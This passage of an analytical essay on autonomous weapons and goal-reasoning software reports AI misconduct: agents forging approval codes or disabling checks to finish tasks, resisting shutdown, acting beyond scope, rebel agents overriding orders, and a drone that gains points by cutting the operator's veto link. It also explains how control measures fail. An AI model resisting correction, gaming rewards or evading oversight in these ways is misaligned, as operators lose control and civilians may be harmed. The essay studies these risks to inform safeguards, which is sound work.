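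Seven detectors monitor for events that could require a new goal. These are an unexpected missile, an enemy aircraft that has switched its plan or target, an enemy approaching the range at which it could attack, a battle that differs too much from the program's predictions, low fuel, a lack of ammunition, and an enemy that has become an easy target. Rules written by experts then determine whether the program needs a new goal. Sometimes a new plan for the old goal is enough. When the program does need a new goal, it follows priorities from the mission briefing, which might put one high-value aircraft above all others.

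The researchers tested the Tactical Battle Manager in four-against-four battles with a scripted opponent that former fighter pilots had helped to design. They generated 100 starting positions and ran each one twice, swapping the teams for the second run. The program won 165 of the 200 battles and lost 5. The other 30 reached the twenty-minute limit with aircraft left on both sides.

The score is weaker evidence for the value of changing goals than it seems. When the researchers simplified all five main components, the program still beat the scripted opponent by 133 to 23. Much of the advantage therefore came from something else, perhaps from simulating each tactic before using it. The program also made its predictions with a lighter version of the simulator that ran the battles, so its model of how aircraft and missiles behave matched the test conditions more closely than it would match a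 real enemy.

A better test of goal change pitted the full program against a version whose only detector was for incoming missiles. The full program changed goals about five times as often and won by 124 to 53. The most common trigger was an error in its own predictions, followed by the appearance of an easy target. Noticing more discrepancies helped it win, but the contest didn't test whether a commander would have approved each new goal. In separate simulations, fighter pilots who led one to three of these wingmen reported a lighter workload and a generally good opinion of the program. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how many goal changes the pilots would have vetoed.

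### How a small error changes the mission

Under one of the program's rules, when an enemy aircraft starts attacking the wingman, the program changes its goal if the aircraft is closer than a set distance and otherwise ignores the discrepancy.

Suppose the set distance is 40 kilometres and the wingman is escorting its pilot home. An enemy aircraft 42 kilometres away turns towards the wingman, then turns away a few seconds later. An accurate reading would not trigger the rule, but the sensor reads 39 kilometres. The software works as its designers wrote it, so this three-kilometre error makes it replace the escort goal with an aggressive one. The wingman leaves the pilot and goes to attack. The program may switch back when the enemy turns away, but by then the wingman has used fuel and the pilot is exposed.

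How often this would happen depends on the sensor. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 kilometres, about a quarter of readings would place an aircraft that is actually 42 kilometres away inside the 40-kilometre line. If the program applied the rule to ten readings with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%.

Engineers could require three readings in a row below the line, which would cut the chance that any given set of three causes a false alarm to under 2%. But if the readings come one second apart, an attacker closing at 600 metres per second gets 1.2 kilometres nearer while the program waits for the second and third. Requiring three readings also doesn't help much against jamming that makes every reading wrong in the same direction.

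### Where else the cycle can break

Each step of the cycle can go wrong even when the sensors are accurate. Expectations are only as accurate as the planner's model of the world, which Aha does not assume is complete or correct. If the model underestimates a current, the vehicle will register meaningless discrepancies.

A detector also needs a tolerance, since no measurement matches a prediction exactly. If the tolerance is too narrow, noise will cause false alarms, and if it is too wide, the program will miss real problems. The program can also miss a problem because the relevant data never reach it. During one test of the underwater vehicle, the low-level control software could not determine how the vehicle was moving. It did not report that the vehicle had strayed far off course, so the goal-driven program had nothing to react to.

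The explanation step is the easiest for an enemy to exploit. When the pinging stopped in the underwater trials, the program inferred that no hostile vessel was left in the area. A captain who knew this could switch off the sonar, wait, and catch the vehicle when it came back. The captain could also keep the vehicle from ever surveying a minefield by leaving a cheap pinging buoy there. These tricks cannot work in the same way on a weapon with a fixed goal, because the enemy cannot change that goal by feeding the weapon evidence.

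Designers turned to goal reasoning because they could not list the right goal for every situation. Rules for forming new goals have the same problem when experts write them, because experts can cover only the situations they think of. Programs can instead learn the rules from examples, but they may then do badly in situations unlike those examples.

The ranking step can be short-sighted. In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) call their own earlier program "reactive and myopic" because it selected the next goal without checking how that would affect the rest of the mission. A vehicle might, for example, go off to inspect an unknown vessel and then lack the power to finish its survey.

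The later steps do not correct a bad choice of goal. Once the program has selected the generator truck, the planner looks for the best way to destroy it. The detector then checks whether the attack is going as expected, but not whether the truck was the right target, so the program can carry out a well-planned attack on the wrong target without detecting a problem.

### What newer planning software does

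Much of the later work gives programs less freedom to jump from one goal to another. Wilson and Aha's 2021 program plans a whole sequence of tasks. Each task has a reward and takes time, and the program looks for the sequence with the highest total reward that fits the time available. It can also count risk against a sequence, such as the risk of collision on a route where another vessel is likely to be. In their simulations, one of the four planning methods they tried incurred less risk than either of the two simpler baselines, but none beat both baselines on both reward and risk.

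*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes another approach, from 2023, which computes a replacement goal without a prepared list of candidates. The program selects a goal based on how far it is from the original, how well it fits the actions already taken, and how much effort it would take to achieve. For the drone over the valley, a second radar 30 kilometres away might count as close to the original goal but hard to reach, while the generator truck would be easy to reach but further from the order. Designers can keep the drone nearer to its orders by giving more weight to the distance from the original goal. But the program measures the distance between descriptions of goals, so it can treat very different targets as close, such as a radar's generator and a hospital's generator, whose descriptions may differ by a single word.

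Some military proposals keep a machine's goal fixed but let it relax the limits on how it pursues that goal. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) imagines an uncrewed ground vehicle on an evacuation mission. When conditions change, it slows down to keep its risk moderate, and the commander agrees. It then enters an area without radio contact, compares its options with the commander's intent, relaxes some of its limits and takes an unapproved detour that exceeds its risk threshold. The commander approves the detour afterwards. The scenario shows why an army might want this freedom, but it is fictional and the detour turns out well. If the detour had led through a minefield, the commander would have reviewed it too late to prevent any harm.

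*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) separates constraints that must hold at all times, such as avoiding collisions, from temporary goals that a system generates as the situation changes. Under this arrangement, a drone could switch its target from a radar to a truck, but it could never leave its assigned valley or attack a hospital. This makes changing goals safer, as long as the software can detect when it is about to break a constraint.

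Few current AI systems set their own goals. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they mostly react to prompts, preset objectives or reward functions. This includes language-model agents, which usually receive their goal as a written instruction and work out the steps. The published work of 2025 and 2026 thus points towards software that keeps the goal it was given but has increasing freedom in how to reach it.

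### Programs designed to refuse orders

A system that chooses its own goals can still obey orders. When the human pilot gives the Tactical Battle Manager a command, it switches to the commanded goal at once, whatever goal it had selected for itself. Most goal-reasoning programs behave like this, according to Aha. They depart from their orders only when they can't reach the operator, and then only within limits that reflect what the operator wants. Aha still warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained".

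The same laboratory also studies "rebel agents", programs that can refuse or change an order even when the operator is available. The term comes from 2014 research on computer games, where an honest character might refuse to steal. In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that comes across a serious car crash. It abandons its parcel, flies the injured driver to a hospital and then lacks the fuel to make the delivery. An agent might also refuse because an order has become dangerous, because two people have given it conflicting orders, or because it has information that the operator lacks. Dannenhauer and colleagues concede that such a drone is less predictable, so they insist that it be able to explain itself. They also expect operators who know a drone can rebel to be quicker to blame rebellion for anything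 odd it does.

When an order conflicted with their built-in directives, earlier rebel agents formed a new goal, but the newest keep the assigned goal and look for another way to reach it. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tried this with simulated drones, whose directives were tests that returned "true" when a drone was in a forbidden situation. Five drones had to reach separate destinations on a 20-by-20 grid while ten danger zones appeared and disappeared. Drones that ignored the directive reached two to three destinations on average and entered forbidden squares four to six times per run. Drones that stopped whenever the directive blocked them reached 2 to 2.5, and those that looked for a detour reached 4 to 4.5. Neither the drones that stopped nor those that looked for a detour entered a danger zone.

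The scoring explains part of this result. Each drone started with 38 points and lost 20 for every step into, within or out of a danger zone, so a single crossing used up all its points and obedience was bound to do badly. There was also always a way around the danger zones. If two directives conflict, the program picks one arbitrarily, which would be a serious flaw in a weapon that had to choose between entering a no-fly zone and flying low over a crowd.

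A second study by the same team tests what happens when a program may put other people's needs above its orders. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), funded by the Office of Naval Research, ran five designs through 1,000 simulated rescue missions. Each mission had five victims, each with a deadline. The operator assigned one victim to the rescue vehicle, which could carry two people at a time. The vehicle could cross hazard zones, but doing so broke a rule. The table gives the results for the condition in which crossing a hazard zone took no extra time.

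| Design | May divert to other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Rule-following | No | Yes | No | 81% |
| Utilitarian and rule-following | Yes | Yes | No | 51% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81% |

The two designs that could divert freely failed to rescue the assigned victim in many missions because of how they computed benefit. Picking up a nearby person added 50 points at once. A death would subtract 100, but the program looked ahead only as far as the pickup, so it usually did not count the assigned victim's later death. The dutiful design first checked whether it could still reach the assigned victim in time. It completed far more assigned rescues than an otherwise similar design without the check, and saved more people overall (1.54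 per mission against 1.36). But it still failed about one assigned rescue in five because it would not enter hazard zones, even if an operator would have thought the risk worth taking.

### The case for and against refusal

The argument for building refusal into machines usually starts with guide dogs. A trained dog will disobey an order to step into the road if a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants AI systems to behave similarly. They would keep standing aims, such as the user's safety, and infer the user's goal and plan. If the plan conflicted with those aims, they would suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this mathematically as a game between a human leader and a machine follower. The drone over the valley shows why this is attractive. If a school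 bus stops beside the radar after the operator has approved the attack, the drone's camera may detect it before the operator does, and a drone that can refuse might save the children.

Mirsky also sets out many of the arguments against letting machines disobey. Someone could exploit that ability to get around a machine's safeguards. Responsibility becomes harder to assign when the machine has overruled a person. An override that seems wrong to people may erode their trust even when it turns out well, and that trust matters in military operations. For these reasons, Mirsky would start with settings where the machine's goals match its users', such as guiding blind people, before moving on to harder ones such as law enforcement. Mirsky would also leave ultimate control with human designers.

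The danger of a weapon that disobeys depends largely on what it refuses to do. A drone that refuses to attack may let an enemy escape, and in some battles people will die as a result, but it does not kill anyone by mistake. A drone can kill by mistake if it refuses an order to abort, or if it attacks something else because it computes a greater benefit. The literature on rebel agents uses the same word for all three behaviors. An enemy could exploit even the safest kind of refusal, for instance by parking a bus next to every radar so that drones won't attack it.

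Muñoz-Avila and colleagues want to add a feature to their *R-HTN* program that would keep a person in control by letting the operator overrule a refusal. But the best argument for refusal is that the machine sometimes has information the operator lacks. If the operator can overrule it without seeing what it has detected, the bus beside the radar is no safer than before. The drone would have to send the picture with its refusal, and the operator would need time to look at it.

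## When the weapon's goal departs from the commander's intent

A weapon can keep its assigned goal for a whole mission and still defeat the purpose of its orders. Commander's intent is the result a commander wants, including limits the order may not state. A commander has to put that intent into words, and engineers have to turn the words into something a program can compute. Part of the intent can get lost at either stage.

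### What an order leaves out

Suppose a commander orders a drone to disable the radar in a valley because bombers will cross it at noon. The commander also wants the drone to spare the farmhouse next to the radar, stay out of a neutral country's airspace and return if someone cancels the attack. A human pilot would understand most of this without being told. Nobody could write down every such wish in advance, because people think of many of them only when a situation brings them up.

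The drone's planner maximises a score, and the engineers award one point for every minute between eleven and noon in which the radar is silent. The planner compares two plans. In the first, the drone spends ten minutes approaching behind a ridge and then has an 80% chance of destroying the radar, which is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 points on average. In the second, the drone circles in plain view. The crew switches the radar off after two minutes and leaves it off while the drone is overhead, which is worth 58 points. The planner selects the second plan. At noon the drone flies home and the crew switches the radar back on, so it is working when the bombers arrive.

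Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes as satisfying the letter of a request while violating its spirit. It is part of the wider problem of alignment, or keeping a system's actions consistent with what people want. Diplomats who negotiate over autonomous weapons rarely use these terms, according to Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, and speak instead of norms, accountability and humanitarian law. But a military lawyer who asks whether a weapon preserves the commander's intent is asking much the same question as an alignment researcher.

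The gap also appears in systems that learn by trial and error. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on tasks with rules that didn't affect the final result, such as checking a condition before acting or not repeating a request that somebody had just refused. Agents rewarded only for results learned to do the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Agents that were also penalised for each breach almost never broke the rules and still succeeded at the tasks. Penalties are a good remedy when somebody has thought of the rule and a computer can check it, but they don't help with wishes that nobody has stated.

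### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The best-known example of a weapon with a badly stated goal is fictional. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's account of his talk. In the simulation Hamilton described, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each attack and sometimes refused. Hamilton said the drone then killed the operator because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

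The society included the anecdote in its conference highlights under the heading "Is Skynet here already?" Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* credits this reference to the *Terminator* films with drawing attention to the story. On June 1, DroneXL (2023) reported it as an event in a recent US military simulation, and Aviacionline describes alarm in both the specialist and the mass media. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*, the Air Force denied on Thursday evening that any such test had taken place, and on Friday the society announced that Hamilton had retracted his comments.

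Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation, but that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The War Zone wondered whether Air Force headquarters would know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base, but his own statement rules one out.

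The story therefore isn't evidence about how any drone has behaved, but it can still be useful as an argument. Simple arithmetic shows where the argument works and where it fails.

### What a veto is worth to a planner

Suppose a drone can reach ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator vetoes three of them, perhaps because they stand near houses. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if the vetoes have no effect. A planner that compares only totals will therefore bypass the operator whenever the deductions for time, fuel and penalties come to less than 30 points.

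With a large enough penalty for killing the operator, the drone would lose more points than it gained by doing so, but it would still lose none for destroying the tower. Engineers could change the rules in other ways, and the table shows how many points the drone would earn under each.

| Rule | Drone obeys the vetoes | Drone fires at vetoed sites | Drone cuts the link before the vetoes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
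| 10 points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| As above, but a vetoed site costs 10 points | 70 | 40 | 100 |
| 10 points per site destroyed and 10 per veto obeyed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 points per site, but the weapon stays locked until the operator approves each shot | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the weapon no longer gains by openly disobeying a veto, but it can gain by cutting the link, because a site does not count as vetoed if the message never arrives. The third rule removes the advantage of both tricks but creates a new problem. Holding fire uses no fuel or ammunition, so a planner that takes fuel and ammunition into account might propose sites next to schools to collect vetoes.

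Requiring the operator's approval for each attack works best, because the drone cannot fire if the operator is silent. Hamilton's story included this requirement, so killing the operator should have left the drone unable to attack. The War Zone asked whether the imagined drone could rewrite its own limits, and why its designers had only deducted points for attacks on friendly forces instead of making them impossible. The approval requirement fails only if the software can bypass it or forge an approval.

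As with any full resistance, the 30 points affect the drone's behaviour only if its planner represents the operator's power to interfere and has some way to block it. The planner must also predict a veto before one arrives and look several steps ahead. A planner that considers one step at a time will assign no value to destroying the tower and will attack the nearest missile site. Training alone could produce a cruder version of this resistance, but only if somebody had built a simulator with an operator or a tower that the drone could destroy.

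The software in a simpler weapon such as the Harpy does not represent a person who might object, and it does not compare plans. Even the Tactical Battle Manager, which changes its own goals, does not compare a pilot's command with them. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on text that contains a great deal about operators, orders, passwords and radio links.

### Where armies may use language-model agents

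A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model interprets instructions, plans steps and uses tools to carry them out. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Rickli and Knappe (2026) expect such agents to reach headquarters long before they fly drones. They consider it plausible that within one to three years agents will help commanders follow a battle, draft plans, run war games and write military software. They also expect cyber attacks that agents carry out from start to finish. They consider weapons that an agent controls for a whole mission speculative and more than three years away.

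Rickli and Knappe write that most of the AI in today's weapons follows fixed rules. Ukrainian manufacturers, however, are reportedly working on drones with language models in their navigation software, which could let an operator tell a drone to enter a building without steering it through the door. Rickli and Knappe expect the first uses to be closer to the American Thunderforge project, for which Scale AI won a contract in March 2025. Thunderforge's agents are meant to simulate battles and refine proposed courses of action.

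Rickli and Knappe worry that an agent might misinterpret the goals people give it, or that a weapon might put its task ahead of limiting harm to civilians. They cite Hamilton's story, which they correctly label a thought experiment, and say that such scenarios may become more likely as agents gain autonomy.

### Six failures of military agents

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) divides this worry into six failures, each stemming from something that language-model agents can do and most older military automation cannot. The examples below are invented.

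Interpretive divergence means that an agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it. For example, a commander tells a group of drones to "secure the bridge", meaning that they should watch it. The enemy has planted reports of saboteurs nearby, which lead the agent to treat the genuine order as permission to attack anyone who approaches.

In correction absorption, the agent acknowledges a correction, but its new plan is almost the same as the old one. For example, a drone told to leave a village alone might move its flight path by 300 metres but keep its camera on the same street.

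Belief resistance occurs when the agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's word. For example, the operator reports that a convoy is carrying food, but the agent keeps it on its target list because twenty sensor readings match military trucks. The agent might be right, so it is hard to write a rule against this failure.

Sahoo calls the fourth failure "commitment irreversibility". For example, an agent moves a tanker aircraft forward, reassigns an air-defence battery and sends coordinates to an ally. It has permission for each step, but together they commit the commander to an attack. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a civilian test, where some agents got around a ban on a transfer by splitting it into smaller actions that the rules allowed, although nobody had asked them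 to evade anything.

State divergence develops on long missions, when the operator's information about the agent falls out of date. For example, an operator might order a drone back to "the previous search area" when the drone has changed areas twice since its last report, so it flies to the wrong one. Cascade severance affects groups, as when one hacked drone behaves strangely and the others respond by trusting incoming messages less, including the operator's. Their behavior then looks strange to each other, and the distrust spreads.

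Sahoo writes that four of the six have no equivalent in traditional automation. This is true of a drone that follows waypoints, but human staffs have always misread orders and worked around corrections. Software can now do the same, quickly and in many copies.

To detect absorbed corrections, Sahoo proposes a correction impact ratio:

CIR = (actual change in behaviour) / (intended change in behaviour)

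A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means it had almost no effect. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

In Sahoo's main example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three accept it. Five minutes later, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. The drone that has collected the most false evidence acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. In response, the control system restricts the whole group to reversible actions. The commander then resets the drone's beliefs about the target, and by minute 45 the mission is back to normal.

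Sahoo invented this scenario, including its numbers and the smooth recovery, to show how the scheme would work. The ratio compares amounts of change but ignores their direction, so a drone that moved all its sensors from one wrong place to another could score a perfect 1.

The drone in the scenario would probably have kept watching the target even if nobody had been able to correct it, so its behavior counts as error under the test that separates error from resistance. It gives bad evidence too much weight and isn't acting to keep the commander from interfering.

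### Where human judgement goes

Sahoo assumes that good measurements can keep people in control of agents. Davidovic (2026), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, doubts that this is possible for one important group of uses. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* is about agents that combine sensor data and manage a battle during the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it), well before anyone fires.

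A commander might say that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and ask the agent to work out which. The agent searches all the available data and finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes. Older software could not have done this, because somebody would have had to program the goal in advance. But the agent has also decided which evidence counts and how much certainty is enough.

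Davidovic attributes this shift to four features that also make agents attractive to armies. An agent takes initiative, for instance by sending another drone for a second look without asking anyone. It interprets language, including the rules about when to consult a person. It breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation develops. It also remembers earlier missions, so it may respond differently to two cases that look identical to the operator. The operator then cannot easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or took account of something the operator never saw.

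Davidovic argues that a commander who approves a strike exercises little judgement if an agent selected the evidence, and compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges. The officer's omission explains much more than the prosecutor's signature about why an innocent person ended up in court.

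Davidovic also considers two other points at which humans might still exercise judgement. Developers and testers do so before the agent goes into service, but their intentions no longer explain what it does once it has reworked its goals and updated its memory. Supervisors could watch the agent at work, but it processes so much information that they would need help from other agents, which would also have to make interpretations.

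The comparison with the prosecutor is persuasive, but it applies to human staff as well as machines, since the officer who hid the alibi was human. Commanders have always depended on staff who filter information for them, so judgement has always rested partly with whoever selects the evidence. The difference is that a court can question and punish an officer but not a machine. The strength of Davidovic's argument also depends on scale. A commander considering three trucks can look at the pictures. But according to Rickli and Knappe, American forces struck around a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, about one every minute and a half, with the reported help of a language model that proposed and ranked them.

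Military thinkers disagree about what to do. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that today's large staffs are too slow and should be replaced by smaller ones with AI agents, which can cut the time some decisions take from days to minutes. Writers for the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, call it "fundamentally inappropriate" to make autonomous agents the main drivers of military command. They want AI to support human judgement without replacing it. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends that governments stop treating a human signature as the main safeguard. Instead, Davidovic wants them to demand better testing, limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and some controls that no language model interprets.

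### Do agents put the task first?

Sahoo and Davidovic both reason from what agents can do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often agents actually pursue a task despite instructions meant to limit it.

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models office tasks that were impossible to finish without breaking a written rule. In one, the agent had to release new software, but a manager had not issued the approval code. The agent could stop and report the problem, or it could forge the code or disable the check. Across all the tasks, agents with ordinary instructions broke the rule in 29.2% of runs. When the researchers told the agents to see the job through, and repeated this whenever they tried to stop early, the figure rose to 58.3%.

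Having a user in the conversation reduced violations only when the user asked questions. Among the three openly available models, the violation rate was 68.8% when the agent worked alone under pressure to finish, and 65.3% when a user kept saying they trusted the agent. It fell to 41.7% when a user asked after each step whether the agent was confident, and why. The researchers designed the tasks to force a conflict, so these figures don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Still, an instruction to persist, which developers add because it improves performance, makes agents more likely to break a rule.

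Pressure from the person an agent is talking to can have a similar effect. In *Concordat* (2026), agents for an airline and other businesses had to get a clear "yes" from the customer before each change. They always did so with cooperative customers. When customers pushed back, an agent based on Anthropic's Haiku model made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and one based on OpenAI's gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50 tasks. The violations disappeared when the software withheld the tools for making changes until the customer had agreed. *MetaAct* (2026) likewise reports that adding a rule to an agent's instructions left violations largely unchanged, while blocking the forbidden action eliminated them.

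Checks on the final result can miss broken instructions. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use everyday apps, 30.6% of failed attempts reached the right end state but broke an instruction along the way. The designers had added instructions until a reference model failed, so this share is higher than it would be in normal use. Gamage (2026) found in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that some models stop obeying prohibitions in long conversations but still carry out positive orders. The prohibitions concerned trivial formatting, but if the same happened with more serious ones, a drone's agent might keep following "find the radar" after it had stopped following "stay out of the northern sector".

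The experiments most relevant to control test whether an agent stops when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven current models 63,000 times. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work, and the worst model reached 11.7% in one setting. Some failures were mild, such as asking for a delay, but some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and kept working. The researchers classified the agent's stated reason as "task comes first" in 12% to 26% of the failures.

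When Biyani and colleagues ran tests without the signature check, agents failed to stop much more often. In one setting, the failure rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers then hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen 3.8, which often ignored genuine requests, stopped for none. A weapon that couldn't distinguish genuine requests from fake ones would be either hard for its owners to stop or easy for the enemy to stop.

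It is less certain why agents resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a scenario in which an AI model had interfered with its own shutdown. The researchers concluded that the model was treating the task as its main goal, and the interference vanished when they stated that shutdown took priority. So the model seems to have misunderstood its priorities rather than tried to preserve itself. However, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to.

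Evidence also comes from outside planned experiments on obedience. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes a British study that collected nearly 700 real cases of AI systems ignoring users, evading safeguards or deceiving people. We can't calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many millions of tasks went well. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face in pursuit of their assigned tasks. A few weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 122 test runs with seven models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, sometimes when they could have completed the task as intended.

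Experts interpret these incidents differently. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that people had asked the systems to hack and the systems did, so talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, stressed that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful, and that companies with every reason to prevent this had failed. Both views can be right. None of this evidence implies that the agents have aims of their own, but an agent that disables its off switch to finish an assigned task is still resisting correction, and its operator has still lost control.

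### From software tests to weapons

These percentages probably don't apply to weapons, because most weapons contain no language model and many can take only a few actions. An office agent that can run any command on a computer has far more ways around a rule than a drone that can only turn, climb, transmit and dive. Engineers can also put the trigger behind a separate circuit that the agent cannot reach, much as developers can withhold a tool from a software agent.

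Results do not even carry over reliably from one software test to another. Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on four safety tests. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also found that how safe a model appears depends on how realistic its surroundings are. A model that does well in an office test may therefore do badly in a cockpit, and vice versa. Project Ploughshares also warns that a system might comply during testing and behave differently once in service.

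Other features of war would probably make matters worse. Armies value persistence, so an order to a weapon is likely to resemble the instruction that doubled violations in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Jamming cuts weapons off from their operators. Fighters hide near hospitals and schools, so a weapon will often meet targets that it can't attack without breaking a rule. Enemies will send false stop orders, and safeguards against those may make genuine ones less effective. Giving a model a physical body doesn't seem to prevent the problem. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes interfered with its own shutdown.

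Even a low rate of ignored stop orders would also matter more in a weapon, which could kill people, than in a coding agent, which might lose a developer some work. Biyani and colleagues found that agents failed to obey 1.4% of stop requests in recorded sessions with real software developers. If weapons failed at the same rate, and each failure were independent, an army that sent 50 stop orders would have about an even chance of at least one failure. The real rate for weapons could be far lower or far higher, since nobody has published a comparable test of one.

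The results apply best to the planning and targeting software that Rickli and Knappe expect first. Those agents would use similar language models, take orders in plain language and work with databases and messages, much like the agents in the experiments. Such an agent could cause a wrongful strike without controlling a weapon, for example by deleting a warning about a nearby school from a target file because the warning kept it from finishing the list.

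## When the weapon misidentifies what it sees

A drone can follow its orders exactly, respond to every stop command and still attack a tractor because its software has labelled the tractor a tank. Such errors are older than today's AI. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft that their software had classified as missiles.

### From the camera to the attack

Suppose the drone over the valley carries a camera instead of a radio receiver and has to find tanks. The camera produces a grid of brightness values many times a second. A detector marks regions that stand out from the ground. A program called a classifier then scores how well each region fits categories such as "tank" and "truck". If the tank score passes a threshold engineers have set, the program selects the object, tracking software keeps it in the centre of the picture, and the drone dives.

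Many drones with machine vision use only the last of these steps. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* describes the Russian Tyuvik, which homes in on a target after its operator has picked one, so a person has looked at the object before the software takes over. An autonomous weapon relies on the classifier's score instead of a person's check.

Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* explains that developers feed a neural network large numbers of tank photos, and the network picks up patterns in them. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels match the ones people gave the photos, without anyone writing rules for recognising a tank. But the network may pick up patterns that aren't part of the tank. If most of the tanks in the photos stood on churned mud and most of the tractors in green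 fields, mud will have helped the network label the photos correctly, and it may label a tractor in a muddy field as a tank.

### Why a confident score can be wrong

Many classifiers convert their raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. With three categories, it is:

p(tank) = e^z(tank) / (e^z(tank) + e^z(truck) + e^z(empty ground))

Here *z* is the raw score for each category and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose the camera picks up a combine harvester, which never appeared in the training photos. The raw scores are 6 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for empty ground, so the formula gives "tank" 98%. Raw scores of 2, −2 and −3 would also give 98%, because only the differences between the scores matter. The percentage therefore measures how much better "tank" fits than the other labels, and it can be high even when no label fits well.

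Engineers can check such percentages by collecting test objects that scored about 98% and counting how many were tanks. If only 80% were, they can rescale the scores. They can also add a "none of these" category. Both fixes work for objects and conditions similar to those in the test.

### Snow, nets and decoys

In war, a weapon's camera often captures images unlike those its recognition network was trained on. Snow changes the background, a low sun throws long shadows, and fog blurs the details that distinguish a gun barrel from a pole. A new camera or a higher flight path changes how many pixels a vehicle fills. A network that learned from clear summer footage was not trained for these conditions, and its confidence scores may stay high as its accuracy drops.

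More varied training data is the obvious remedy. According to Сизов, the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to a library for training military software. The footage covers different kinds of weather and terrain, and the company's chief executive stresses that it is real, not simulated. Training on it should reduce errors in that war, but would probably help less in a jungle or at sea. The footage is also less varied than the number of hours suggests, because an hour above one trench contains thousands of nearly identical pictures.

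An enemy is harder to deal with than the weather because the enemy reacts. Crews can hang nets over a tank or weld a cage around it so its outline no longer matches the training photos. They can also put out dummy tanks so that drones waste their explosives. Bystanders are in most danger when soldiers travel in ordinary vans. If engineers respond by making the classifier less strict so that it identifies those vans as targets, it will also identify civilian vans as targets.

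### When lawful targets are rare

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the objects it flags if few of the objects it searches are targets. Suppose a drone surveys an area with 10,000 objects, such as vehicles, sheds and haystacks, of which 20 are lawful targets. If its classifier finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else, it will flag about 19 targets and 50 other objects.

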